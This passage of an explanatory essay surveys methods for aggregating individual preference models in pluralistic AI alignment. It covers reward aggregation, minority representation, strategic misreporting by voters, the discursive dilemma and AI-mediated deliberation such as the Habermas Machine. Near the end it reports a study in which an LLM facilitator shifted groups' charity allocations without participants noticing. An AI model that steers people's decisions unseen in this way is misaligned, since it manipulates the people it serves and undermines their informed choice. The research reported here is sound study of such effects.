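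Wu and colleagues compared the results with answers that people had revised. Higher scores mean a closer match:

| | Overlap in wording (ROUGE-L) | Similarity (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single agent, loyalty | 0.138 | 0.866 |
| All five answers combined directly | 0.132 | 0.865 |
| Best earlier system, by Dognin and colleagues | 0.145 | 0.875 |
| Best version of VAS-CFA | 0.169 | 0.885 |

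However, VAS-CFA picked the best of its 26 candidates by comparing them with the human answer, which would not exist for a new question. The single agents' answers were not selected this way, so the comparison favors VAS-CFA. The finding that combining rankings worked better than combining scores is more trustworthy, because both methods had the same advantage.

VAS-CFA also keeps only one claim from the discussion, which is closer to selecting one view than to combining several. Its agents represent values rather than people. Ana values both fairness and care, and an agent for each would not reproduce how she weighs one against the other.

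### Comparisons on real data

Federated RLHF combines rewards rather than answers. A central server generates answers, and each group scores them with its own reward model. The server receives only the scores, so the groups' data stays private. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) tested four ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, the highest score, and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far.

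The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. In one task, a small language model had to rank the possible answers to a survey question by popularity. The table shows how closely the model's ranking matched each country's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a fairness index that equals 1 when the model matches every country equally well.

| Combination rule | Fairness | Average match | Match for the worst-served country |
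|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Highest score | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Lowest score | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| No reward training | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The plain average did best for the worst-served country, and using the lowest score did slightly worse than the other rules, even though it should protect that country. The gaps are small. The adaptive rule becomes a plain average when the groups' scores are already similar, and the two gave almost identical results in several other set-ups.

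These groups are real, but each country counted as one voter with one set of views, so the comparison left out disagreement within countries. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tries to preserve such disagreement by training several reward models together. If 70% of people prefer one answer, about 70% of the reward models should score it higher. On data from human annotators, eight reward models reflected the annotators' disagreements better than a single model could even if it always matched the majority, and most of the gain came from the first six. But the data did not identify the annotators, so none of the eight models represents a particular person.

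*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studied 50 randomly chosen individual respondents from each survey panel. A weighted combination of language models matched a person's opinions better than the best single model did, and adding more models generally helped. This method could improve Ana's model, but it doesn't combine her model with Ben's.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* provides the most relevant comparison. It fitted a separate set of weights to each person, using data on kidney allocation, food donations, Moral Machine dilemmas and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators. The paper then calculated how well several combined models would serve each person, compared with a random choice between the two options in each case.

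With the chatbot data, results varied widely, and some people did worse than under random choice, whether the combined model used everyone's average weights, ordinary RLHF or the choices of a randomly selected person. People disagreed less about kidneys and food. They mostly differed in how much each feature mattered rather than whether it counted for or against an option, so the choice of method matters less there.

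The researchers also prove that, in a simplified setting, ordinary RLHF has the same average effect on each person as picking a random annotator for every question and following that annotator's choice. This holds if people's values are weighted sums of features, the questions the model gets after training resemble those in training, and developers don't push the model further towards the highest-scoring answers. The result follows from the same balancing of totals that makes the reward model match a Borda count.

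All of this depends on how accurate the individual models are. On choices they had not been trained on, they correctly predicted 88% about kidneys, 80% about food donations and 75% about chatbot answers, but only 60% about Moral Machine dilemmas. The study also did not ask participants to make joint decisions, so there were none to compare the results with.

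## What happens to minorities, and when members misreport their views?

Averaging the members' weights gives every member the same influence on the combined model, but a group with 30% of the members may not win 30% of its disagreements with the rest. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) calculated how many disagreements such a group would win under the Moral Machine system's averaging method, first if everyone answers honestly and then if people answer strategically.

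### The minority's share of disputed cases

Feffer and colleagues divide the population into a majority and a minority, and assume that everyone within each group has the same weights. With two features, we can draw a person's weights as an arrow. The first weight sets how far right the arrow points, and the second how far up. All the arrows have the same length, so people differ only in direction.

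A choice between options *x* and *z* also gives an arrow, *x* − *z*, the difference between their features. A person prefers *x* if this arrow points within 90° of their own. Two people disagree when it points within 90° of one person's arrow but not the other's. If their arrows are 60° apart, the directions on which they disagree fill two wedges of 60° each, or a third of the full circle. So if the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, these two people disagree in a third of cases.

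The combined arrow lies somewhere between the majority's and the minority's. The minority wins a dispute only if the combined model disagrees with the majority about it, which gives a simple formula:

minority's share of disputes = (angle between combined and majority) / (angle between minority and majority)

Suppose the minority has 30% of the members, and its arrow, (0, 1), is at right angles to the majority's, (1, 0). The average is then (0.7, 0.3), which points 23° away from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 23/90, or about 26%, of the disputes.

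If the groups are 150° apart, the minority's arrow is (−0.87, 0.5) and the average is (0.44, 0.15). The average is 19° from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins about 13% of the disagreements. The groups now pull in opposite directions on the first feature, so much of the minority's influence shortens the average arrow instead of turning it. That part of its influence is wasted because an arrow's length doesn't affect how it ranks options.

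| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases in dispute | Disputes that a 30% minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority therefore loses most on the questions where it disagrees most with the majority. It would do even worse if the members' models chose between each pair of options by majority vote, because the 70% would then win every dispute.

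Real groups are less uniform than this, and real options don't differ equally in every direction. Feffer and colleagues expect the problem to persist in more varied populations, but they don't measure it there.

The formula also suggests a fix, which is to point the combined arrow 30% of the way round from the majority's arrow to the minority's. The minority then wins exactly 30% of the disputes. When the two arrows are 150° apart, the combined arrow would be 45° from the majority's instead of 19°. This is easy with two groups, but when members' arrows point in many directions, a single combined arrow may not be able to give every faction its share.

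### Outvoted raters

Reward models that learn from pooled comparisons have a related problem. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences, then fitted one reward model to both. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. Its accuracy for that group fell to 49% when the first group was only twice as large, and to 42%, which is worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times as large.

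*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that developers should fix this while training the reward model, because later adjustments leave the cause in place. One easy change is to stop settling raters' disagreements before training.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated chatbot responses on five-point scales. People who rated the same response disagreed about 85% of the time. The researchers used the toxicity ratings to train seven language models, handling the disagreements in five different ways:

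| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than keeping only the majority rating. Some of this could come from having more data, since each response had about three ratings instead of one. But averaging the ratings also leaves one per response, and it worked almost as well, so much of the benefit seems to come from letting outvoted raters affect the result. However, this comparison measured only toxicity, as scored by another language model, and a less toxic model doesn't necessarily represent the outvoted raters' views better.

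### Serving the worst-off group first

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a stronger remedy. Their method sorts users into groups by how they answer and learns a reward model for each group. Each training step then improves the language model for whichever group it currently serves worst.

In one test, GPT-4 compared the new model's answers with the original model's. The new model won 57.5% of the time by the first group's preferences and 60% by the second's. With a single reward model, the win rates were 55% and 45% when the first group was ten times as large, and 56% and 52% when the groups were equal in size. So the method helped the second group without hurting the first.

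That may be because the groups' preferences were partly compatible. In another of the paper's tests, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can be both. The drug committee's three policies can't be combined so easily.

Attending only to the worst-off group also means ignoring everyone else at that step. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, say that this lowers overall alignment, and they develop the adaptive weighting from their earlier work as an alternative. Each group's weight depends on *h*, a running average of how well the model has matched that group so far, and is proportional to

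e^((1 − *h*) / 0.1)

A group with an average of 0.5 gets about 2.7 times the weight of a group with an average of 0.6, but every group keeps some influence. In tests on opinion surveys, this weighting improved the match for the worst-served group by up to 28% compared with plain averaging. In most set-ups, it also gave a better overall match than serving the worst-off group first. The researchers measured the match against another model's predictions of each group's answers, so errors in those predictions could affect the results.

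Many rules fall between maximising the average and helping only the worst-off. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe building a small portfolio of systems that comes close to the best result for a wide range of these rules. People could then compare what the systems do before choosing one. They would still have to decide whether a group's size should matter, because a strict worst-off rule protects a group of one as much as a group of 49.

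### A fair share over many decisions

A committee that decides many cases can satisfy different members in different cases. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies voting rules that give groups a share of the decisions over time, without anyone having to define the groups in advance. Roughly, if 30% of the voters agree in every round, they should get what they want in at least 30% of the rounds. If they agree in only half the rounds, that minimum falls to 15%.

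One of these rules, Sequential Phragmén, builds on ideas that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén published in the 1890s. Each decision adds one unit of load, which its supporters share. In each round, the rule picks the option whose supporters would then have the lowest average load, including load from earlier rounds.

Suppose a committee has seven members who always want to treat the youngest first and three who always want a lottery. In the first round, a win would put a load of 1/7 on each of the seven or 1/3 on each of the three, so youngest first wins because its load is lower. It also wins the second round, because another win would raise the seven's load to 2/7 each, still below 1/3. In the third round, a win would raise their load to 3/7 each, so the lottery wins. After ten rounds, youngest first has won seven times and the lottery three times. Under majority voting, youngest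 first would have won all ten.

Chandak and colleagues tested proportional rules on Moral Machine data. Individual visitors had answered too few questions for accurate models, so the researchers trained one model for each of 197 countries. The models then voted in 100 rounds of dilemmas designed to cause disagreement. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly than choosing the option with the most votes did, and the less satisfied countries did better.

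The researchers also trained a single model on equal numbers of answers from every country. This pooled model still chose the option with the most votes in 84% of rounds, and satisfaction was about as uneven as under ordinary voting. Because the test treats each country as one voter, it doesn't show what happens to minorities within countries.

Proportional rules can reduce average satisfaction, but sometimes only slightly. In data from local ballots in California and Colorado, one such rule produced almost the same average satisfaction as ordinary voting and spread it more evenly. But that rule needs to know every decision in advance, and a hospital doesn't know which patients will arrive next month. Counting decisions also treats them as equally important, so a minority could get its share in cases that hardly matter to it. Chandak and colleagues suggest weighting decisions by importance.

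### Drawing one member at random

A simpler method is to draw one member at random for each case and follow that member's model. A 30% minority then decides 30% of cases on average, but it has about a 3% chance of deciding none in a run of ten. Feffer and colleagues cite older objections that the method leaves too much to chance and that one person's preferences may be a poor basis for major decisions.

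The method also requires each member's favourite, which pooled comparisons don't reveal. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that different groups can produce identical comparisons. Suppose half the members rank the policies lottery, youngest first, sickest first, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every comparison splits 50–50, and youngest first is nobody's favourite. If half instead rank them youngest first, lottery, sickest first, and the other half the reverse, every comparison still splits 50–50, but youngest first is the favourite of half the group. Models tuned to each member would distinguish the two cases.

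For developers who have only pooled comparisons, Kim and colleagues propose an approximation. The share of people who like an option best can't exceed the share who prefer it to its strongest rival. The method uses that second share as the option's upper limit and chooses among the options with probabilities proportional to their limits. In the group where 55 members share Ana's ranking (lottery, youngest, sickest) and 45 share Ben's (youngest, sickest, lottery), the limits are 55% for the lottery, 45% for youngest first and zero for sickest first. The probabilities therefore match the two groups' shares exactly.

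A method that gives every group its share cannot also always choose an option that beats all the others by majority vote. In a test with film rankings, people preferred the proportional method's choice to a random film 60% of the time. Ordinary RLHF did better on this measure, at 78%, but never chose some groups' favourites.

### Treating like cases differently

Another objection to taking turns or drawing names is that the group acts on no consistent principle. In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a legislature, divided over abortion, that bans it for women born in even years and allows it for women born in odd years. Dworkin thought most people would reject this law, even though it gives each side part of what it wants and opponents of abortion might prefer it to a law that allows every abortion.

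He called such compromises "checkerboard" laws. He thought they could be fair to both sides but lacked integrity, which requires a community to treat everyone by one coherent set of principles. Neither side believes that a woman's year of birth is relevant to whether she may have an abortion.

The ten-member committee's decisions form a checkerboard too. A young patient who loses the lottery in round three would have received the drug in round two. Explaining that the minority was due a win would do little for the patient, and nobody on the committee thinks the date justifies the difference.

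Defenders of proportional rules can reply that fairness over time matters too. If the same seven members win every vote, the other three have no real influence and little reason to accept the system as theirs. Taking turns also follows a consistent principle about how members should share power. Dworkin could accept all this, since he agreed that fairness counts in favour of such compromises, but he thought fairness wasn't enough to justify them.

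The strength of the objection depends on the decision. Dworkin accepted arbitrary divisions in some matters, such as banning parking on alternate sides of a street on alternate days. Food donations seem closer to parking than to abortion, because two pantries can both have good claims and the one that misses out this week can come first next week. But a patient who misses out on a scarce drug may not get another chance. The committee could avoid the checkerboard by applying one compromise that its members could accept to everybody, such as a lottery with extra tickets for younger patients.

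### Gaining by misreporting

So far we have assumed that members report their views honestly. In the group of 100, the Borda count picks youngest first, although Ana's 55 supporters prefer the lottery. They can make the lottery win by exaggerating their opposition to youngest first and putting it last. But if Ben's 45 supporters expect this, they can block the lottery by putting their second choice, sickest first, at the top.

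| Borda points | Everyone is honest | Ana's side misreports | Both sides misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first | 145 | 90 | 45 |
| Lottery | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Sickest first | 45 | 100 | 145 |

When both sides misreport, sickest first wins, although all 100 members honestly think it is worse than youngest first.

Other voting rules have similar weaknesses. Suppose a rule always picks a single winner from the members' rankings, and at least three options can win. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that, unless the rule is a dictatorship, a member can sometimes get a better result by misreporting. The theorem doesn't imply that people will often have a chance to gain, or that they will notice it. With only two options, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie.

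Adding up scores makes exaggeration easier. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two people and two features. Suppose Ana cares only about the first feature and Ben only about the second. Option A has 0.5 of each, while option B has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. If both are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If Ana instead claims to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, her reported score for A falls to 0, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Ana gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.5.

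Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under a method that maximises total scores, one dishonest member can, in the worst case, ruin the result for the whole group. Serving the worst-off group first doesn't prevent manipulation either. But any method that never rewards misreporting will sometimes deliver no more than 1/*k* of the possible total value, where *k* is the number of members.

### When the majority misreports too

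Under averaging, strategic reporting helps the majority most. In the earlier example, where a 30% minority's arrow is at right angles to the majority's, the minority wins 26% of the disputes if everyone is honest. But the majority can report an arrow 25° away from its true one, on the side opposite the minority, at about (0.90, −0.43). Averaging this with the minority's (0, 1), weighted by group size, gives (0.63, 0), which points in the majority's true direction. The minority then wins none of the disputes, and no change in its own report would help.

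This outcome is stable because neither group can do better by changing only its own report. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always cancel the minority's influence in this way, so it wins every dispute in any stable outcome. They consider only outcomes in which each group settles on one report and does not randomise. If the two groups are almost completely opposed (beyond about 155° for a 30% minority), there is no stable outcome, because one side or the other always has a reason to change its report again.

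Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group can misreport their views strategically without conspiring, as long as they know how large each group is and where the combined arrow points. Moral Machine visitors were unlikely to know either, but the members of a small committee might know both, especially if the committee publishes their models. Publishing the models could therefore make misreporting easier, even though openness helped to build trust at the food charity.

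Real systems may also reward a kind of exaggeration that Feffer and colleagues exclude by giving all arrows the same length. Under the Thurstone-Mosteller model, people who answer more consistently get larger weights, so a member could gain influence over the average by answering every question according to one rigid rule.

### Medians and longer questionnaires

When the options lie along a line, taking the median prevents this kind of exaggeration. Suppose the committee is deciding how many extra lottery tickets to give each young patient. Ana wants none, Cho wants 2 and Ben wants 10, so the average is 4. If Ben claims to want 100, the average rises to 34, but the median stays at 2. He can move the median only by asking for fewer than 2, which would take it further from what he wants.

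With several features, a system can take the median of the members' weights for each feature separately. In suitable settings, this stops any one member from gaining by misreporting, although several members acting together may still gain. But it doesn't help minorities. In the two-group example, every median weight is the majority's, so the majority wins every dispute even if everyone reports their views honestly.

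Training each individual model on more answers alone only makes it a more accurate model of the views a member pretends to have, so it doesn't make lying harder. Kleine Buening and colleagues' result about one dishonest member holds even when the system has enough answers to learn everyone's reported weights very precisely.

More answers do help if the system also uses a median. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose fitting weights to each person's answers, taking the median for each feature, and choosing the policy that does best under cautious assumptions about the remaining errors. When members have given few answers, errors in the estimated weights can shift the median and create opportunities to gain by lying. The most that a member can gain shrinks in proportion to

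√(*d* / *n*)

where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of answers from each member. Four times as many answers therefore halve the limit. This guarantee requires answers that cover a wide range of cases. It also assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently, which a committee choosing among three fixed policies cannot do.

Virtual democracy may discourage some lies because members train their models before they know which cases will arise. If Ana lies so that her model ranks "youngest first" last, this may help the lottery win. But if a lottery is impossible in some later case, her model will vote for "sickest first", the policy she likes least. However, a lie that usually works will keep helping the member across the cases her model votes on.

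In Kim and colleagues' film test, a group that misreported its views could raise the chance of getting its favourite film by an average of 6 percentage points under ordinary RLHF and 1 point under Nash learning. The gain was less than 0.1 points under a version of their own method that leans slightly towards popular films.

Members can also manipulate the rules that give each group its share over time, as Chandak and colleagues point out. Under Sequential Phragmén, for example, a member can pretend to oppose an option that will win anyway, so that the win isn't counted against her share and she has more influence in later rounds. Drawing one member at random doesn't have this problem. Ana's reported ranking matters only if she is drawn, and then it decides the case, so she does best by reporting her true one.

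## Is a group's ethics more than the sum of its members' judgments?

Even if nobody misreports and every individual model is accurate, the committee's judgments may be inconsistent with one another. Suppose it has to decide whether to stop treating a patient on life support. All three members agree that treatment may stop if and only if the patient's consent is valid and recovery is hopeless. Ana thinks both conditions hold. Ben thinks the consent is valid but still sees some hope of recovery. Cho sees no hope but doubts that the consent is valid, because the patient was heavily sedated when she gave it.

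| | Is the consent valid? | Is recovery hopeless? | May treatment stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cho | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority's answers break the rule that everyone accepts. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and legal scholars call it the doctrinal paradox because it can arise when several judges decide one case. As in a majority cycle, the majority is a different set of members on each question: Ana and Ben on consent, Ana and Cho on recovery, and Ben and Cho on the decision.

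A language model trained on the majority's answer to each question would learn all three answers. It could then tell the patient's family that her consent was valid and her recovery hopeless, but that treatment had to continue.

### Why another voting rule doesn't help

In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit turned the dilemma into a theorem, which founded the formal study of judgment aggregation, according to *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026). It resembles Arrow's theorem but concerns yes-or-no judgments instead of rankings. List and Pettit considered four conditions on a method for combining such judgments:

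- It works for any set of members, as long as each member is consistent.
- It treats all members alike.
- It treats all claims alike. If the support of certain members is enough for the group to accept one claim, their support is enough for any other.
- It gives the group an answer to every question, and the answers are consistent.

They proved that no method can meet all four when a group has to judge two separate claims and also whether both are true.

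In the committee's case, two members think the consent is valid, two think recovery is hopeless, and two think treatment may not stop. A method that treats all members equally and all claims equally must accept all three claims or none. Accepting all three breaks the rule. Accepting none also breaks it, because the group would then hold that the consent is invalid and recovery possible, but that treatment may stop.

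A larger group can have the same problem. Suppose that in a group of 100, 40 people accept both conditions, 20 accept only the first, 20 only the second, and 20 neither. Each of the three claims then has 60 supporters, so the same argument applies.

Combining numerical judgments can produce contradictions too, as Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. Suppose each member estimates a patient's chance of survival with a drug, the chance without it, and the difference. Ana says 60% and 20%, a difference of 40 points. Ben says 50% and 40%, a difference of 10, and Cho says 90% and 60%, a difference of 30. The medians are 60%, 40% and 30 points, although 60 minus 40 is 20. So the median can protect a committee against exaggeration but can also make its judgments inconsistent. Dietrich and List still think the median method performs reasonably well overall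 when judged on accuracy and resistance to manipulation as well as consistency.

### Voting on the reasons or on the decision

The committee can escape the dilemma by treating some questions as more basic than others. It could vote on the two conditions and apply the rule to reach a decision, which would stop treatment, or it could vote only on the decision, which would continue treatment.

If the conditions are questions of fact, the two procedures can be compared for accuracy. Suppose each of the three members judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, and all these judgments are independent:

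| | Voting on the conditions | Voting on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, and treatment stops (correct) | 80% | 70% |
| Only one holds, but treatment stops (wrong) | 9% | 7% |
| Neither holds, but treatment stops (wrong) | 1% | 0.5% |

Voting on each condition is more accurate than voting on the decision when stopping treatment is permissible, but it also wrongly stops treatment slightly more often, which is the worse mistake if the patient might have recovered. If both conditions hold and members are right about each one 70% of the time, only 49% of them will correctly judge that both hold. As the group grows, a vote on the decision then becomes almost certain to be wrong, while votes on the conditions become almost certain to be right.

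Voting on the conditions also gives the family an explanation. If the committee votes only on the decision, it can't say which condition the patient failed to meet, because for each condition, most members think she met it. But Ben can manipulate a vote on the conditions. He wants treatment to continue, and he can get that result by pretending to doubt the consent.

The self-driving car and food-donation systems combine votes only on the decision, because each person's model predicts which option that person would choose, not what they believe about each reason. Combining votes on reasons would require models of those beliefs and a rule connecting reasons to decisions that all the members accept. Members often disagree about that rule. For example, the kidney interviewees who counted heavy drinking against a patient had different reasons for doing so, and a vote on whether the patient drank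 heavily would not resolve that difference.

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit favour giving some questions priority. They argue that a group has to answer for its judgments over time, as a person does. If the committee ruled last month that consent under sedation counts, and this week that a patient has no hope, it can't ignore those rulings when it decides whether to stop her treatment. A coherent group must therefore sometimes hold a view that most of its members deny.

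The group may even hold a view that all its members reject. Suppose the rule has a third condition, that a second doctor agrees, and each member thinks a different condition is unmet. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the group decides to stop treatment, although all three members think it should continue. The group's view still depends entirely on what its members think, but its view on a question isn't determined by their views on that question alone.

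This is convincing for a court, which has to give reasons that later courts can apply. It is less convincing when every member of a hospital committee thinks the patient should go on living. The contradiction then seems more like a reason to reopen the discussion than to stop treatment. List and Pettit allow for this too, since a group can take a provisional vote, notice that the results conflict, and decide together which judgment to revise. A combined model could easily detect the conflict, but the members may not know which judgment they would give up until they have talked.

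### What the members would accept after talking

Many political philosophers hold the deliberative view, on which a group's ethics consists of what its members come to accept after exchanging reasons. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described the ideal discussion as one in which only the "unforced force of the better argument" changes anyone's mind.

Suppose Ben spoke to the patient a week before her sedation, and she told him clearly that she wanted treatment to stop. Once Cho hears this, Cho accepts both conditions, and a majority supports stopping. But Cho might instead convince Ben that the patient was already confused that week, and a majority would then reject the consent. Either conversation would end the dilemma, but they lead to opposite decisions.

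Models tuned to the members' private answers would reproduce the original table, however accurate they were, because the members haven't made their later judgments yet. A developer could try to predict how Cho would respond to Ben's argument, but in the HugAgent tests, GPT-4o was poor at predicting when people would change their minds about health care.

Public discussion has changed how the United States allocates kidneys. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how the country revised its system after patients and others objected that it might discriminate against older people and neglect medical urgency. In a process that took 20 years, experts, patients and advocates discussed the trade-offs over many rounds. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the resulting algorithm, which weighs ten factors.

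### What talk can do to a group

Defenders of aggregation reply that real discussion seldom resembles the ideal. If Ana is a senior consultant and Cho is new to the committee, Cho may give way without being persuaded. A vote based on private answers would at least count what Cho thought before the discussion.

Much evidence supports this worry. Speaking time in groups often depends heavily on status and gender. Xia, Wang and colleagues describe two ways like-minded people can drive one another to extremes: arguments for the dominant view pile up, and minority members adjust their opinions to fit what seems normal in the group. Some speakers also exaggerate their views to gain influence. Research on citizens' assemblies, which bring together a random sample of the public, finds that discussion can make opinions more alike or more polarised, and decisions better or worse.

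The view a committee reaches after discussion might reflect its best reasons or its most confident speaker. Collecting judgments privately avoids social pressure, but members don't hear each other's reasons. Several AI systems are designed to let members share reasons with less social pressure.

### Writing a statement that everyone might accept

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind from DeepMind. In the study, 3,211 people in the UK, working in 746 small groups, wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model used each group's opinions to draft 16 statements that the members might all accept. A reward model then predicted how strongly each person would agree with each draft, based on the opinion that person had written.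 It served as an individual model for each member, although its only information about them was a paragraph.

The system then combined the predicted agreement scores, *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, with the formula

W = ((*u*₁¹⁻ᵅ + *u*₂¹⁻ᵅ + … + *u*ₙ¹⁻ᵅ) / *n*)^(1/(1−α))

and chose the draft with the highest W. Here α sets how much inequality counts against a draft. When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. As α grows, the least satisfied members count for more, until only the least satisfied one matters. (When α is 1, the system multiplies the scores and takes the *n*th root.) If three people's predicted scores are 7, 7 and 1 for one draft and 5, 5 and 4 for another, the average favours the first draft, but with α at 1 the second wins by 4.6 to 3.7.

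The main version used the average. Participants preferred its best statement to the best opinion written by another member of their group about 65% of the time. About half the questions divided the group at the start, and on 41% of those, the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

Bakker and colleagues also checked whether the statements reflected the particular group or were merely agreeable. They sometimes left out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone. Those members agreed with the resulting statement about half a point less on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality nearly the same. Changing α made no reliable difference to how people rated the statements. Although the choice of α matters a great deal in theory, it may matter little when all the drafts are already compromises.

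Such a compromise can leave out a change that more than one member wants. In one example, a member wanted lower speed limits to reduce pollution and deaths. Another accepted the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. A third thought the limits were mostly fine. The system produced a statement that the current limits were appropriate, but that there should be stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of fast driving on pollution. The statement included points from the first two members but not the reductions they both wanted.

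### The Habermas Machine

Bakker and several of the same researchers then built the Habermas Machine, which lets people answer back. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five. Each round has four steps:

1. Everyone privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
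2. A language model drafts many group statements. A reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to find the most promising drafts.
3. The members rank these drafts themselves, and each writes a private criticism of the winner.
4. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the members rank those too.

The second step is virtual democracy applied to sentences. Its voting rule, the Schulze method, compares drafts two at a time. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares the chains of majorities leading from each draft in a pair to the other. A chain is only as strong as its narrowest majority, and the draft with the stronger chain ranks higher. Near-identical drafts don't distort the result, as they can with the Borda count.

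Using individual models this way is less risky than letting them make the decision. If the reward model misjudges Cho, a good draft may never reach the committee, but Cho still votes on the drafts that do. The predictions are also useful. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, the simulated election mattered most for how strongly people endorsed the statements.

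In the most direct test, a member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator and was promised a bonus for success. The groups compared the mediators' statements with the system's, and people preferred the system's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and their groups had no round of criticism.

People's opinions also moved, which matters more for the deliberative view. Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. When members of other groups only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement didn't change, so the benefit came from more than seeing what others thought. It might not have needed an AI, because opinions also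 converged in the rounds that the human mediators won.

It is less clear how much people changed their minds. After two thirds of the rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. But after 60% of rounds, they said their view hadn't changed. Some people may only have found a better way to express what they already believed.

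The statements represented minority opinions fairly well. People who disagreed with the majority made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 0.36. People's opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but views did not shift on Brexit, which people had been arguing about for years.

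### Does agreeing on a statement count as deliberation?

Because the members of these groups never spoke to each other, *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the process "a very controlled form of deliberation." BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support deliberation in ways that enhance its human and relational side. In the Habermas Machine, Ben could write that the patient had told him her wishes, but Cho would learn this only if the system put it in a statement, and Cho couldn't ask Ben questions.

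In their 2026 paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept part of this criticism. Private mediation protects people from social pressure, but it may not build the trust and empathy that help a group carry out what it has agreed. They also warn that seeking endorsement from thousands of participants could produce short, bland statements. The system also doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement.

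Another objection is to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system optimised for consensus may conflict with Habermas's theory, which doesn't make consensus the purpose of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues had answered a similar worry in 2024, saying that a statement can record disagreement and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion. That answer is reasonable for a public consultation but helps less when a committee has to act.

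The Habermas Machine does not avoid the discursive dilemma either. It treats each question separately, so the committee could endorse one statement that the consent is valid, another that recovery is hopeless, and a third that treatment should continue.

A different experiment shows how a system might influence a group without anyone noticing. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people discuss in groups of three how to divide real money among charities. In some rounds, a language model joined the five-minute chat as a facilitator. It didn't increase agreement, but it shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having the facilitator, mostly because they felt it included everyone, although participation was as unequal as without it. They also reported more trust in the process under the same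 conditions in which the facilitator shifted the result.

The Habermas Machine has a different role, and Tessler and colleagues found no sign that biased statements caused the changes of opinion in their study. But the result is a reason not to judge such systems by how fair people find them.

### Asking which value is wiser

To build a moral graph, researchers ask people which values they would grow into, rather than looking for a sentence that everyone can endorse. The Meaning Alignment Institute describes its first trial, with 500 Americans, in *OpenAI x DFT*. Participants considered how ChatGPT should respond to difficult messages, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A chatbot asked for their reasons to find the value behind a slogan. For example, someone who said the girl should talk to a religious leader might really care that she has wise mentors. The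 chatbot wrote each value on a card, which the participant could edit.

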